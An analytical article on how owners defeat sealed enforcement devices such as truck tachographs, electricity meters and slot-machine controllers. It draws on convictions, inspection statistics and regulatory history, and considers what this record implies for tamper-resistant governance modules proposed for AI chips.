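# Tampering with sealed enforcement devices in trucks, electricity meters and gaming machines, and what it implies for AI chip interlocks

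## What sealed enforcement devices do and why owners tamper with them

A sealed enforcement device is a closed device that sits on an owner's premises or vehicle and records or limits what the owner does. James Watt sold steam engines and also licensed his patents, and his inspectors billed customers for royalties by reading a sealed counter that recorded the engine's revolutions. Anderson (2020), in *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, presents this counter as the start of a long line of such devices. Failures are well documented for three later ones: the tachograph in a truck, the electricity meter in a home or business, and the controller in a slot machine. Each spends years, mostly unwatched, within reach of somebody who would profit from a false reading. Researchers now propose putting sealed modules on AI chips, which makes these earlier failures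 relevant to chip design.

The tachograph enforces limits on how long truck and coach drivers may drive without rest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) defines it as equipment that records a vehicle's movement, including its speed, and certain periods of its drivers' activity. The haulage firm typically owns both the truck and the tachograph. Only fitters, workshops and vehicle manufacturers approved by a national authority may install or repair the device, and they seal it after checking that it works. Inspectors read it with a special smart card, and an approved workshop examines it at least every two years. A firm that defeats it gets more hours out of each truck, and the driver gets home sooner. The speed limiter on European trucks also relies on the tachograph, so tampering with that one device can allow both longer hours and higher speeds. Anderson calls this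 a design error, because it gives the driver two reasons to attack the same device.

An electricity meter enforces payment for power. The customer who might tamper with it usually does not own it. Depending on the country, it belongs to the company that runs the local network or the one that sells the electricity, a difference Anderson attributes to historical accident. The utility seals the meter and reads it in person or, with a smart meter, remotely. A prepayment meter also cuts the supply when the customer's credit runs out. Customers who defeat any of these meters pay less for their electricity.

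A slot machine's controller is the board and stored program that decide the results and count the money. The machine must play the game the regulator approved and account for the money it takes in. A casino or other operator owns the machine but does not control access to all of it. South Dakota Administrative Rules' *Slot machine specifications* (1989) require the logic boards and memory to be in a separate locked or sealed area, which nobody may enter without the state regulator's approval. Any seal must come from the regulator. The Missouri Code of Regulations, title 11, section 45-5.192, requires newer machines to let a state agent authenticate the stored program through a port outside the locked logic compartment. An operator who altered the program could pay players less than the approved odds or hide takings from the tax authority.

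### The parts of a sealed device

All of these devices have the same five parts. A sensor detects the regulated activity. A link carries the signal to a sealed unit, which holds the processor and memory. The sealed unit keeps a record, operates a cut-off, or does both. A reporting channel carries the result to whoever enforces the rule.

| Part | Truck tachograph | Electricity meter | Slot machine |
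|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Motion sensor on the gearbox | Current and voltage sensing | Coin and banknote acceptors, player's buttons |
| Link | Cable from gearbox to cab | Wiring inside the meter | Wiring inside the cabinet |
| Sealed unit | Vehicle unit, the recording computer in the cab | Meter case and its electronics | Controller in a locked compartment |
| Record or cut-off | Record of driving, speed and driver activity | Running total of energy; a supply switch in prepayment meters | Counts of money and games; a lock-up that stops play |
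| Reporting channel | Smart cards, printouts, short-range radio to the roadside | Meter reader or remote link | Central monitoring system, inspector's port |

The layout matters because an attacker needs to defeat only one part. A meter holds its sensor and its record in one case, whereas a tachograph's parts are spread along the vehicle and its cable runs through machinery that the owner may work on at leisure. European Union law therefore requires seals on the vulnerable connections, including the one between motion sensor and gearbox, as well as on the components themselves.

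A tachograph records how a truck is driven, but a slot machine's controller runs the game that the regulator wants to control, so anyone who changes its program can change both the game and the record of it. Regulators therefore focus on securing the compartment that houses the controller. The Oklahoma Administrative Code's *Logic compartment* rule puts every processor involved in game play behind its own locked door. *Electronic Gaming Device Cabinets*, a standard from the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO), also requires the machine to detect when doors to these areas are opened and report it to a central monitoring system. Under another AGCO standard, that system alerts the operator in real time. The alert helps against a thief or a crooked employee, but does little against a crooked operator unless the regulator also reads the log.

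A reporting channel can also accurately transmit a false record. In May 2010 the FBI circulated an alert about altered smart meters, after a utility in Puerto Rico asked for help with widespread power theft. KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a computer security news site, obtained the alert. The altered meters still reported some consumption, so they appeared to work normally, and because they were read remotely, no employee needed to visit them.

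### Tamper resistance, tamper evidence and interlocks

Tamper resistance is how hard it is to alter a device. Tamper evidence is how reliably an alteration leaves a trace visible to an inspector. Smith's (2011) encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* sets a stricter standard, under which the trace must be an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. The entry also lists tamper detection, in which the device senses an intrusion, and tamper response, in which the device acts on the intrusion, for example by erasing its secret keys. According to Smith, engineers tend to regard "tamper-proof" as only an aspiration.

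A seal is meant to record entry, not to stop or delay it, according to the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which spent years testing seals. A steel box with a good lock resists entry, but it may show nothing if somebody opens it with a copied key. A seal's record is useful only if an inspector looks at it and the intruder cannot restore or replace the seal. The second condition is hard to meet. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, studied 94 seals from commercial makers and the United States government, most of them in widespread use, and learned how to defeat all of them. They were specialists, so their result does not measure how often truckers or casino owners defeat seals, but it does mean that an intact seal is weaker evidence of an intact device than it looks.

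An interlock blocks operation unless a condition is met. A device that only records lets the forbidden act go ahead and leaves the consequences to somebody else. The tachograph mostly records, so a truck still moves after its driver has run out of legal hours. European Union law bars automatic fines based on the data that newer tachographs send to the roadside, so an officer has to follow up. A prepayment meter is an interlock. Slot machines contain one too, at least in Ontario, where AGCO requires the machine to check its critical software at start-up and to become unplayable if that software is compromised.

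An interlock blocks a violation automatically, so nobody has to arrive in time to stop it. But its designers must choose what happens when it breaks. If a broken electricity meter cuts off the supply, an honest customer loses power, but if it leaves the supply on, customers can gain by breaking it. Anderson, who worked on South Africa's prepayment meters, describes one make that gave unlimited credit once part of its circuitry was destroyed. Customers found this out, and destroying the circuitry became common.

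### Breaking the rule without touching the device

Procedural evasion means breaking the rule while the device works correctly. Anderson gives the example of a haulage company with depots in Dundee and Southampton. The trip of roughly 500 miles takes about ten hours, too long for one driver to make legally every day. Running one truck each way daily should therefore take four drivers, but the company uses two. They set out from opposite ends, meet near the middle, swap trucks, put fresh paper charts in the tachographs and drive home. The seals are intact and the readings are accurate, but each driver's charts make it look as if he spent every other night at the halfway point.

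Anderson reports that in a survey of 1,060 convictions of drivers and operators from before the digital tachograph, about 70% of the offences exploited procedural weaknesses and did not involve tampering. The survey covers only offences that led to convictions, so it misses devices that inspectors could not find. Hidden electronic devices accounted for under 1% of the convictions, but officials believed their use was much more widespread. Even so, a perfectly tamper-resistant tachograph would not have prevented most of the offences in the survey.

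Digital tachographs gave drivers a simpler way to cheat, which was to drive on somebody else's driver card. The *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, written by CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS for the European Commission, lists this separately from using a device that modifies the records. Both offences fall in the most serious class.

Tampering is not always easy to separate from procedural fraud. Wiring a bypass around an electricity meter fits better with tampering, because it alters the connection between the meter and the supply, and an inspector can find the alteration on the spot. Anderson groups it with procedural fraud, and the meter does still correctly measure whatever passes through it.

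### Who fits the device

Most new trucks in Europe come with a tachograph, but the European Union has also required retrofits to existing vehicles. Trucks working across borders with analogue or first-generation digital tachographs had to switch to the latest model by the end of 2024, and those with the first "smart" model had until August 2025. Since 1 July 2026 the requirement has also covered vans of more than 2.5 tonnes in international transport, regardless of when they were registered, according to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS. Many of these vans had never had a tachograph before.

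A slot machine cannot run without its controller, so the manufacturer installs it at the factory. Regulators may therefore introduce new security rules through new machines. Missouri's requirement for an inspection port, for example, applies to designs submitted after November 2011. Electricity meters are installed in existing buildings, but the utility is replacing its own property. Anderson notes that where the network company owns the meters, a contractor can replace a whole street's meters at a time.

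None of these programmes relies on owners to install the device that constrains them. The van tachograph comes closest to a retrofit on the owner's own equipment, but an approved workshop installs it.

This record matters to people who want to verify limits on AI computing because they need a device that works in similar conditions. States are reluctant to restrain their own AI programmes without assurance that rivals are doing the same, and equally reluctant to let rivals inspect those programmes closely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that would check how the chip is used and could block forbidden uses. For chips already in service, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes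 retrofitted mechanisms among its means of verification. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, but that a guarantee about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip when somebody breaks in. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that tamper evidence is the right standard and rates hardware enforcement among the least mature options. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, leave open whether external measures can cover every chip that lacks built-in security. Tachographs, meters and slot machines have a long history of use by people who want to defeat them, which security modules for AI chips lack.

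### The owner's calculation

Suppose an owner cares only about money. Let G be the gain from tampering in each period, p the chance of being caught in that period, F the penalty, C the cost of the defeat, and L the number of periods it lasts. Tampering pays when

G > p × F + C / L

According to KrebsOnSecurity's account of the FBI's alert, confidential sources put the price of reprogramming a home meter at $300 to $1,000, and the bureau reported that an altered meter typically cut the bill by 50 to 75 percent. A hypothetical household that pays $100 a month and keeps the altered meter for five years would gain between $33 a month (saving $50 at a cost of about $17) and $70 a month (saving $75 at a cost of $5). The expected penalty must exceed that gain to make tampering unprofitable. If the customer has a 10% risk of being caught each year, the penalty has to be roughly $4,000 to $8,400.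 Businesses can recover their money faster, since reprogramming a commercial meter cost about $3,000, which a firm with a $2,000 monthly bill would save in two or three months.

The term enforcers most often struggle to raise is p, the chance of an inspection multiplied by the inspection's sensitivity (the chance that inspecting a tampered device finds the tampering). If inspectors reach one truck in twenty each year and detect the tampering in half of the manipulated tachographs they examine, a cheating owner has a 2.5% chance of being caught each year.

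Sensitivity also makes it harder to measure how common tampering is. The share of inspections that find tampering (the hit rate) is not enough to establish the share of all devices in use that have been tampered with (the prevalence). If 10% of trucks carry a manipulated tachograph and inspectors miss half of them, random checks will have a hit rate of only 5%. If inspectors pick out suspicious trucks instead, the hit rate will be higher, perhaps well above the true prevalence.

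The penalty deters tampering only if somebody collects it. Anderson reports that foreign truck drivers whom British inspectors sent to court often failed to appear, so their effective penalty, F, was close to zero whatever the statute said.

The formula leaves out honesty, among other things. Plenty of householders could save money by tampering and never consider it. According to Anderson, most people will not cheat unless someone makes it seem easy and safe by industrialising it. Customers decide using their own estimate of p, and a seller of ready-made ways to tamper lowers that estimate as well as C. In Puerto Rico, for example, the FBI believed that former employees of the meter's manufacturer and employees of the utility were altering meters for cash and training others to do the same.

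## How tachographs work and how they have been defeated

A digital tachograph records a driver's working day from the rotation of a part in the truck's gearbox. The data passes from a motion sensor through a cable to the vehicle unit, and then to the driver card. Each new generation has kept this chain and added defences. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS give the dates from which new vehicles needed each generation.

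| New vehicles from | Device | Main defences added |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Analogue tachograph | Seals, later armoured cables |
| May 2006 | First digital generation | Smart cards, encrypted check on the motion sensor |
| October 2012 | First digital generation, version 3 | Second source of motion data |
| June 2019 | Smart tachograph, version 1 | Satellite positioning, remote reading, new seals |
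| August 2023 | Smart tachograph, version 2 | Authenticated satellite signal, automatic record of border crossings |

### From the gearbox to the driver card

*Cryptographic security mechanisms of the next generation digital tachograph system* (Colak, Bishop and colleagues, 2012), written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, describes the first generation of digital tachographs. A toothed ring turns inside the gearbox or the sensor. Each passing tooth slightly disturbs a magnetic field, and a component in the sensor converts the disturbance into an electrical pulse. An approved workshop screws the sensor into place and seals it to the gearbox. Encryption cannot protect this step, because there are no data to encrypt until the sensor has produced a pulse.

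The pulses travel unencrypted to the cab along a four-wire cable, which also powers the sensor and carries a second, encrypted channel. To set up that channel, a workshop has to pair the sensor with the vehicle unit. Every vehicle unit holds one half of a master key, and every workshop card holds the other half. When the fitter inserts the card, the unit combines the halves, and the unit and sensor use the result to authenticate each other and agree on a new secret key. That key lasts until the next pairing, which can be up to two years later. An owner without a workshop card should therefore be unable to substitute his own sensor.

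The encrypted channel protects the pulses indirectly. The sensor and the vehicle unit each keep a running count of them. At intervals the unit sends the sensor a challenge that includes a random number, and the sensor returns that number with its own count, both encrypted. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. If the counts agree, the unit accepts that it is connected to the right sensor and that nobody has removed or inserted pulses.

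The vehicle unit, which the workshop also seals, then converts pulses into speed. If the workshop has set it to k pulses per kilometre and r pulses arrive each second, the speed in kilometres per hour is 3,600 × r / k. At 8,000 pulses per kilometre, 200 pulses a second means 90 km/h. The unit keeps second-by-second speeds for the last 24 hours and about a year of driver activity. It also logs faults, power interruptions, clock changes and recent calibrations.

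When a driver inserts his card, the card and the vehicle unit authenticate each other. Each has its own pair of cryptographic keys, which a national authority has certified under a single European root authority. The card stores at least 28 days of the driver's activity. Data that a firm or an inspector downloads carry a digital signature, so a later change to the file would be detectable.

This exchange doesn't check that the driver is the person named on the card. According to *Monitoring and Metering*, drivers borrow cards from friends who seldom need them, and some get a second card by applying from an address in another country. A driver can also destroy his card and drive legally for 15 days while he waits for a replacement. Static electricity ruins perhaps 1% of cards a year, so a prosecutor will struggle to show that an occasional failure was deliberate. TISPOL, a network of traffic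 police forces, and Euro Contrôle Route, a group of transport inspectorates, estimated that misuse of driver cards made up around 40% of all tachograph fraud, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011).

### What the 1,060 British convictions involved

The 1,060 convictions, most of them for procedural evasion, date from the time of the analogue tachograph, which scratched a truck's speed onto a waxed paper disc. The Vehicle Inspectorate surveyed these convictions, and Anderson's *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* broke them down by type of offence in 1998, when he was reviewing the planned digital system for Britain's transport department. The last column below combines his figures for drivers and operators in proportion to their numbers.

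| Type of offence | Drivers (854) | Operators (206) | All (1,060) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural evasion | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| Interference with power supply, cable or seals | 25% | 21% | 24% |
| Tampering with the instrument itself | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Radio-controlled and similar devices | 5 convictions | 1 conviction | Under 1% |

*Monitoring and Metering*, written two decades later, puts the second category at about 20%, but the original percentages work out closer to a quarter.

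Most of the offences in that category were crude. Drivers put a blown fuse in the tachograph's circuit or shorted out the pulses on their way to the cab. Others loosened the sensor so it no longer registered the gearbox turning, sometimes after bribing a fitter to attach a seal that would give way without breaking. Some firms fitted a switch that let the driver choose between the real sensor and a dummy that never moved. One truck manufacturer tried to stop the fuse trick by putting the anti-lock brakes on the same fuse, but many drivers pulled the fuse anyway and drove without them.

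Electronics had made this kind of tampering easier. The earliest tachographs took their reading from a rotating wire cable, and jamming the mechanism was likely to shear the cable or strip the gears. With electronic equipment, a tamperer can interrupt the pulses without breaking anything. Anderson reports that the move from mechanical to electronic equipment led to a tenfold rise in convictions for tampering with the supply. Stricter policing can also raise convictions, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold rise alone.

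Tampering with the instrument itself usually meant miscalibrating it. A corrupt fitter would set the conversion from pulses to speed so that the tachograph showed about 90% of the truck's true speed.

The six convictions in the last row involved what was then the most advanced equipment. Anderson describes an "interruptor", a plastic cylinder labelled as a Japanese voltage regulator and spliced into the tachograph cable. The driver controlled it with a key fob. One press cut the recorded speed by 10%, a second by 20% and a third to zero, and a fourth returned it to normal. Police who stopped a speeding truck and could not find the interruptor had trouble getting a conviction, because the sealed and apparently well-calibrated tachograph contradicted their radar.

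### Armoured cables and the encrypted count

European rules began to protect the power supply and the cable well before the digital tachograph. After a 1990 regulation, manufacturers added a feature to detect power interruptions, but some implemented it badly. In one model the alarm drove the speed stylus downwards, which left no mark if the truck was standing still when the power came back. A 1995 regulation introduced armoured cables, which reduced the shorting of pulses. Drivers could still fit a blown fuse and claim an electrical fault. The interruptor could be almost anywhere in the truck's wiring, and some miniature versions were inside the tachograph head.

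By 1998 there was general agreement that the cable needed cryptography. The hard part was loading secret keys into the sensor and the vehicle unit, because the fitters who would do it might be working for the cheats. One supplier proposed putting the same key in every sensor. Europe instead adopted a system with a split master key and workshop cards, which gives each sensor its own pairing key and logs every pairing. The log has had flaws. For example, *Monitoring and Metering* mentions a vehicle unit that used the same error code for a new pairing as for a power cut.

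The encrypted count should work well against the interruptor. The encrypted exchange compares the number of pulses that reach the vehicle unit with the number of gearbox teeth that the sensor counts. An interruptor on the cable reduces the number of pulses, so the next comparison exposes it. However, the exchange does not check the sensor's count against the number of teeth that really pass. If somebody feeds the sensor false motion, both counts will be wrong but will still match, and the comparison will succeed.

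### Feeding the genuine sensor false motion

The cheapest way to do this was with a magnet. The sensor detects small magnetic disturbances, and a strong magnet nearby masks them. *Dutch drivers use magnets to commit digitach fraud* (de Jong, 2008) reports that the practice became a scandal in the Netherlands in 2008, after a driver faced dismissal for refusing to use a magnet to work beyond his legal hours. His union made the case public, and a television programme took it up. In Britain, the trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that magistrates in Rochdale had fined a driver £200 for placing a magnet on his gearbox sensor, which made the tachograph show him at rest. The British vehicle inspectorate warned in Commercial Motor's *Tampering with truck electronics is 'risky'* (2009) that a magnet could also make a truck lose its anti-lock braking signal.

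*Monitoring and Metering* describes a more elaborate device from the trade that had sold interruptors, a box of electromagnets and electronics that imitates a gearbox. The driver moves the genuine sensor from the real gearbox to the imitation, and a substitute sensor on the real gearbox sends the box a signal of the truck's motion. On command, the box reproduces all, some or none of that motion. The genuine sensor counts whatever the box produces and encrypts that count correctly. Removing only some of the motion can produce a more believable record than using a magnet, which tends to leave abrupt stops and starts that an inspector may notice.

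According to the European Commission's assessment, companies were openly selling magnets and "exotic devices" designed for tachographs. TISPOL and Euro Contrôle Route told the Commission that these accounted for around 30% of tachograph offences, but the Commission had no measured data of its own on their number.

None of this required breaking a cipher, although the ciphers were not especially strong. Colak and colleagues noted that specialists expected academic researchers to be able to break keys of the tachograph's length by around 2016, and that the law provided no way to replace ageing algorithms. Certification bodies kept approving new devices on the condition that nobody had defeated the mechanisms in practice. Longer keys would have made the comparison between V and S more secure but would not have narrowed the gap between S and M.

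The Joint Research Centre's *Digital Tachograph* (2017), which sets out the official security requirements for certifying a motion sensor, lists disconnection from the gearbox as a threat. Besides the sensor's own defences, it calls for a means of detecting interference with the joint, such as a seal, and for periodic inspections, random checks by law enforcement and trustworthy workshops. A sensor can therefore meet a demanding cryptographic standard, yet the assurance that it is attached to a truck can still depend on a seal and an honest fitter.

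Tachograph seals were poor for a long time. Anderson wrote in 1998 that skilled people could easily defeat them and that better ones were urgently needed. Thirteen years later, the European Commission found that Europe still had no minimum standard for seals. Their quality varied widely between countries, some were fragile and easy to forge, and anyone could buy fakes online. Some operators put seals on components that did not need them, to avoid fines from inspectors who did not know the rules. A common European standard now applies to smart tachographs, but manufacturers could certify their own seals until 28 February 2022, and older devices do not have to use seals that meet the standard.

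It is unclear whether the first digital tachographs were harder to cheat than the paper ones. The Commission wrote in 2011 that enforcement bodies widely regarded them as a great improvement. *Monitoring and Metering* concludes that the change was no improvement overall, and says officials thought digital defeat devices were harder to find. It reports that about 20% of the fleet had gone digital by 2008, somewhat more than expected, and suggests that some operators may have switched early because the new devices were easier to manipulate. However, a couple of years of strong truck sales would have had the same effect. Nobody has collected fraud statistics that compare the two types, so the disagreement rests on the impressions of people who deal with offenders.

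### A second motion source and altered vehicle units

The European Union responded to false motion in 2009. It banned devices that interfere with tachograph data, including those that alter the data "prior to encryption", and required member states to check for them. It also required a second source of motion data in vehicles registered from 2012. This gives the vehicle unit an estimate of M that does not depend on the gearbox sensor. If the sensor reports that the truck is parked but the second source shows it moving, the unit can record the conflict. The Commission expected the new specifications to make manipulation more complicated, though not impossible.

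A second source helps only if nobody has tampered with the vehicle unit's software, because the unit receives both signals and altered software can make it ignore either one. In PlutonLogistics' *Driving with Another Driver's Card Remains a Very "Popular" Offense*, Frederic Martin, who coordinates the Belgian police's work on tachograph manipulation, describes how cheats moved towards altering software. They first used magnets. Police then found trucks with an additional pulse sensor, or with a properly paired sensor with altered internals. Next came altered software for first-generation digital tachographs, which Martin says had been on the market since 2016. Drivers at first switched it on with a USB stick and later with a PIN code.

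The group behind this software operated from Poland. Investigators from Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany and Poland stopped it in 2020, when the software had been on sale for about four years. Police found thousands of affected trucks, with several cases in every EU member state. The total is a lower limit because it includes only the trucks they found.

Dutch inspectors had met the same kind of fraud. In December 2018 the transport inspectorate, ILT, warned its minister in *Fraude met tachografen staat handhaving rij- en rusttijden in de weg* ("Tachograph fraud obstructs enforcement of driving and rest times"), which reached parliament in February 2019. A criminal investigation with the police and the public prosecutor in 2017 and 2018 had shown that fraudsters were now altering circuit boards and software. Magnets and borrowed cards had been fairly easy for inspectors to find, but the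 new manipulations were barely visible at the roadside, if at all, and some came to light only after a long examination.

The investigators examined five of the altered tachographs. The owner had bought them from a company in Eastern Europe, and an officially approved installer had put them into the trucks. The installer was required to read out, calibrate and examine each device and to report any manipulation, but did not do so. A device altered before installation can receive genuine seals, and because nobody has to break them later, they show no sign of the tampering.

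ILT concluded that it could no longer guarantee proper enforcement of driving and rest times, and it questioned whether the tachograph was still reliable. It also suggested that fraud its inspectors could not detect might explain why they were finding fewer offences. Several other European countries had recently reported more advanced manipulation to Euro Contrôle Route, according to the minister's covering letter (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2019). The European Commission was about to hold talks with the manufacturers on improving security and sharing detection methods.

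Anderson had predicted this in 1998. He warned that a digital design would let criminals modify the program code, substitute circuit boards or build bogus tachographs that looked correct from the outside. He based this on bank card fraud, in which criminals had already used altered cash machines and payment terminals. He also predicted large-scale forgery of the smart cards, but he was judging a prototype in which workshop, operator and inspector cards relied on shared secrets. The system that went into service gave each card its own key pair, and the card fraud that police describe mostly involves genuine cards used by people not entitled to use them.

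### Satellite positioning and remote reading

The smart tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles from June 2019, added a satellite receiver, partly to restore a check that the first digital tachographs had removed. Drivers using paper charts had to write down where their day started and ended, and inspectors caught most tampering by comparing such details with the recorded distance. For example, if a chart showed 600 km for a drive from Dundee to Southampton, which is about 800 km, the recorded distance was wrong. The first digital tachographs recorded only the country, or at best the region, and enforcement officers told the Commission that this had made their work harder.

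Smart tachographs use a satellite receiver to record the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of accumulated driving. The receiver also measures movement independently of the motion sensor. Inside GNSS's *Speed Verification in the Smart Tachograph* explains that the device periodically compares the two sets of data and records a "motion conflict" if they differ significantly. Even if a magnet or an imitation gearbox interferes with the motion sensor's data, the receiver can still detect that the truck is moving.

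Satellite signals can be faked too. *Monitoring and Metering* notes that cheap software-controlled radios now let people outside government jam signals or send false ones. Version 2 of the smart tachograph, required in new vehicles from August 2023, is therefore designed to authenticate the signals it receives from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. The authentication service was not ready on time, so the first version 2 devices went into trucks without it and a workshop has to upgrade them later.

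Smart tachographs send warnings of motion conflicts, sensor faults, power interruptions and attempted security breaches by radio to roadside officers, who use them to help choose which trucks to stop. The vehicle unit produces these warnings, so a unit with altered software could report that everything was in order.

Martin says police have already found hardware manipulation in smart tachographs. He does not say how it works or how often they find it, so his account does not show whether the satellite check has made cheating rarer. He thinks each new generation is more secure than the last, but that skilled people will always find a way to defeat it. He also thinks the compulsory replacement of older devices has helped a great deal, because firms with manipulated tachographs had to give them up when they installed new ones. Driving on somebody else's card remains very popular with smart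 tachographs, and none of the additions since 2006 does much to prevent it.

### The security updates of 2026

In 2026, security vulnerabilities in the newest tachographs led to mandatory software updates. Under European law, the authorities that approve tachograph models must inform the Commission when a vulnerability requires action. The Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* lists two affected models, both version 2 smart tachographs. The update became mandatory on 15 July 2026 for Continental's DTCO 1381 4.1 and on 1 September 2026 for several revisions of Stoneridge's SE5000-8.1. The list identifies the vulnerable software versions but does not describe the flaws or indicate whether anyone had exploited them.

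Both models had passed official approval. *Digital Tachograph DTCO 1381 Release 4.1* (2023), from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, certified the Continental device at a level that includes resistance to attackers with high skill and resources. About three years later, that release was on the list of equipment needing a security update. Evaluators had tested the device against the attacks they could think of and carry out at the time. Such testing is valuable, but it cannot cover everything that people discover during years of use.

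Europe has effectively only two suppliers of tachographs, according to the IRU (2026), the international road hauliers' association, so a flaw in one company's software can affect a large part of the market. Such flaws can be repaired through software, which is an advance on the first digital generation, whose rules did not provide for ageing ciphers. But the repair is slow, because a workshop need not install the update until the next periodic inspection, or until first installation if the device is not yet in a vehicle. A truck that passed its two-yearly inspection in early July 2026 could therefore keep its vulnerable software until the summer of 2028, unless something such as a change of tyre size requires an earlier calibration.

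Stoneridge covers the cost of its updates, but Continental, whose tachograph business now operates as Aumovio, makes operators buy a voucher to get the software. The IRU objects that hauliers bought approved equipment in good faith and should not have to pay for defects discovered later. It points out that smartphone makers normally fix security flaws at their own expense, and that Stoneridge's decision shows that charging is a choice. It also expects security updates to become more frequent, which would increase the total cost to operators who have to pay for them.

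The Polish hauliers' association, TLP, has taken the complaint further. *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?*, published by trans.info, reports that TLP sent Aumovio a formal demand for free updates, refunds for operators who have already paid and compensation for the extra workshop labour. TLP has given its members a form for documenting the charges and says it has prepared further legal steps if the company refuses. The voucher system also encourages delay, because even honest owners save money by waiting until the deadline, and owners who want to exploit a flaw have no reason to hurry to the workshop.

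## How many trucks run with a manipulated tachograph

Nobody knows how many trucks run with a manipulated tachograph. In one European campaign in 2020, police found manipulation in 0.16% of the trucks they checked, while Dutch inspectors have found it in as many as 30%. Most of this nearly two-hundredfold gap probably comes from what inspectors counted, which trucks they chose to stop and how much tampering they missed, rather than from real differences between countries.

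### Mass roadside checks

The lowest figures come from campaigns in which police check hundreds of thousands of trucks for many offences, from speeding to loose loads. ROADPOL (2021), a network of European traffic police forces, reported 321 manipulated tachographs among 206,304 trucks in October 2020. In one week of February 2021, its members found 796 among 240,924 trucks, or 0.33%. They also checked 88,505 buses that week, so if some of the 796 were in buses, the rate for trucks is a little lower.

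Tachograph manipulation may be increasing, but ROADPOL's police campaigns can't show it, because the participating countries change. Their number rose from 19 in February 2021 to 29 in 2024, and a police force that is good at finding tampering can change the total by joining or staying away. ROADPOL concluded that manipulation was on the rise, but the count fell a year later. trans.info's *Roadpol* (2022) gives 537 manipulated tachographs in 210,365 trucks (0.26%), under a headline that describes manipulation as increasing. In February 2024 police checked 248,498 trucks and found manipulation only in "isolated cases", according to ROADPOL (2024), which gave no number but quoted a senior officer's view that the problem grows every year.

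British examiners found manipulation at a similar rate. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) carried out 223,000 roadside checks between April 2016 and March 2017 and found just over 440 trucks with manipulated tachographs, or 0.20% of checks, according to the BBC's *Rise in lorry tachograph tampering on UK roads*. The agency believed that another 400 drivers were cheating but could not prove it. Transport Operator's *‘Undetectable’ tacho cheating by foreign operators* reports that both case counts cover only foreign-registered trucks and exclude cases found by police officers.

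Even the total of 440 is uncertain. The BBC also reports that Polish drivers were caught with falsified tachographs 467 times that year and Portuguese drivers 55 times, which makes 522 for those two countries. The national figures may count offences while the total counts trucks, or they may include police cases, but neither outlet explains the mismatch.

The comparable device in North America is the electronic logging device, which records truckers' hours. The 2026 Roadcheck, an annual inspection campaign, focused its driver inspections on tampering with these devices. Inspectors ordered drivers off the road for tampering 146 times, according to Truckers News' *Roadcheck results*. FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) reports 53,271 driver inspections, which gives a rate of 0.27%. Rates across different devices and police forces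 thus range from 0.16% to 0.33%. The similarity may reflect what an officer can prove during a short roadside stop more than how common tampering is.

### Figures that include misuse

The European Commission reported a rate about ten times higher in 2011. Member states had recorded around 300,000 tachograph offences in nine million roadside checks during 2007 and 2008, or about 3%. The Commission took this to mean that 3% of the trucks had a misused or manipulated tachograph, although one truck can account for several offences. The total also includes offences where the driver used somebody else's card or no card. If magnets and similar devices made up around 30% of tachograph offences, as the police and inspectors' networks estimated, inspectors found them in roughly 0.9% of checks.

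ROADPOL's campaigns count improper use separately from manipulation. They recorded 4,255 cases of improper use in February 2021 and 5,520 in February 2022. With these added to the manipulation cases, the totals are 2.1% and 2.9% of the trucks checked, close to the Commission's 3%. Most of the tenfold gap disappears when both figures cover roughly the same offences.

A more recent Spanish count also doesn't separate manipulated tachographs from intact ones that drivers used incorrectly. *Resultados campaña especial camiones y autobuses* (2026), a press release from the national traffic directorate (DGT), says police checked 24,143 trucks and 2,046 buses between 9 and 15 February 2026. They reported 225 truck drivers and 32 bus drivers for incorrect use, fraud or manipulation of the tachograph. Police therefore found manipulation in at most 0.93% of the trucks they checked, and the true share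 could be far lower.

### Inspections that look for tampering

Inspectors find much higher rates of manipulation when they look specifically for tachograph fraud. ILT, the Dutch transport inspectorate, told its minister that checks in 2017 and 2018 had found manipulation of driving and rest times in 5% to 30% of cases. It had earlier told parliament that its targeted inspections found some form of manipulation in one truck in six. ILT's examples of tachograph fraud include driving on another person's card, so these figures probably cover some procedural evasion as well as tampering.

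In Germany, inspectors checked the tachograph records of 22,000 trucks in 2015 and found problems with 5,533, or 25%. *HGVs* (2016), a news item from the European Transport Safety Council, describes these as signs of manipulation, but the German authority did not specify how the devices had been altered. Signs of manipulation are weaker evidence than the proof DVSA required for its 440 cases.

In 1998, Anderson reported that persistent offenders in Britain tended to work for certain operators, and that 20–40% of those operators' vehicles showed signs of past tampering when inspectors examined them closely. The signs included defective seals, calibration faults and suspiciously loose wiring. Some of these have innocent causes, and Anderson noted that steam cleaning often destroys seals. His figure also describes firms that were already under suspicion, so it cannot be applied to the whole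 fleet.

For British drivers in general, he could offer only the consensus of informed people that perhaps 5–10% were persistent offenders and about half offended occasionally. These figures cover every way of breaking the rules, including the many that don't involve tampering with the tachograph.

Police and inspectors' networks also told the Commission informally that British authorities detected fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of their roadside checks. That is 50 to 100 times the rate in DVSA's 2016–17 checks, in the same country and only a few years apart. The Commission was given no account of how officers had chosen the trucks or what they counted as fraud, whereas the DVSA rate is at least based on a known number of checks.

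| Place and date | Vehicles or basis | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
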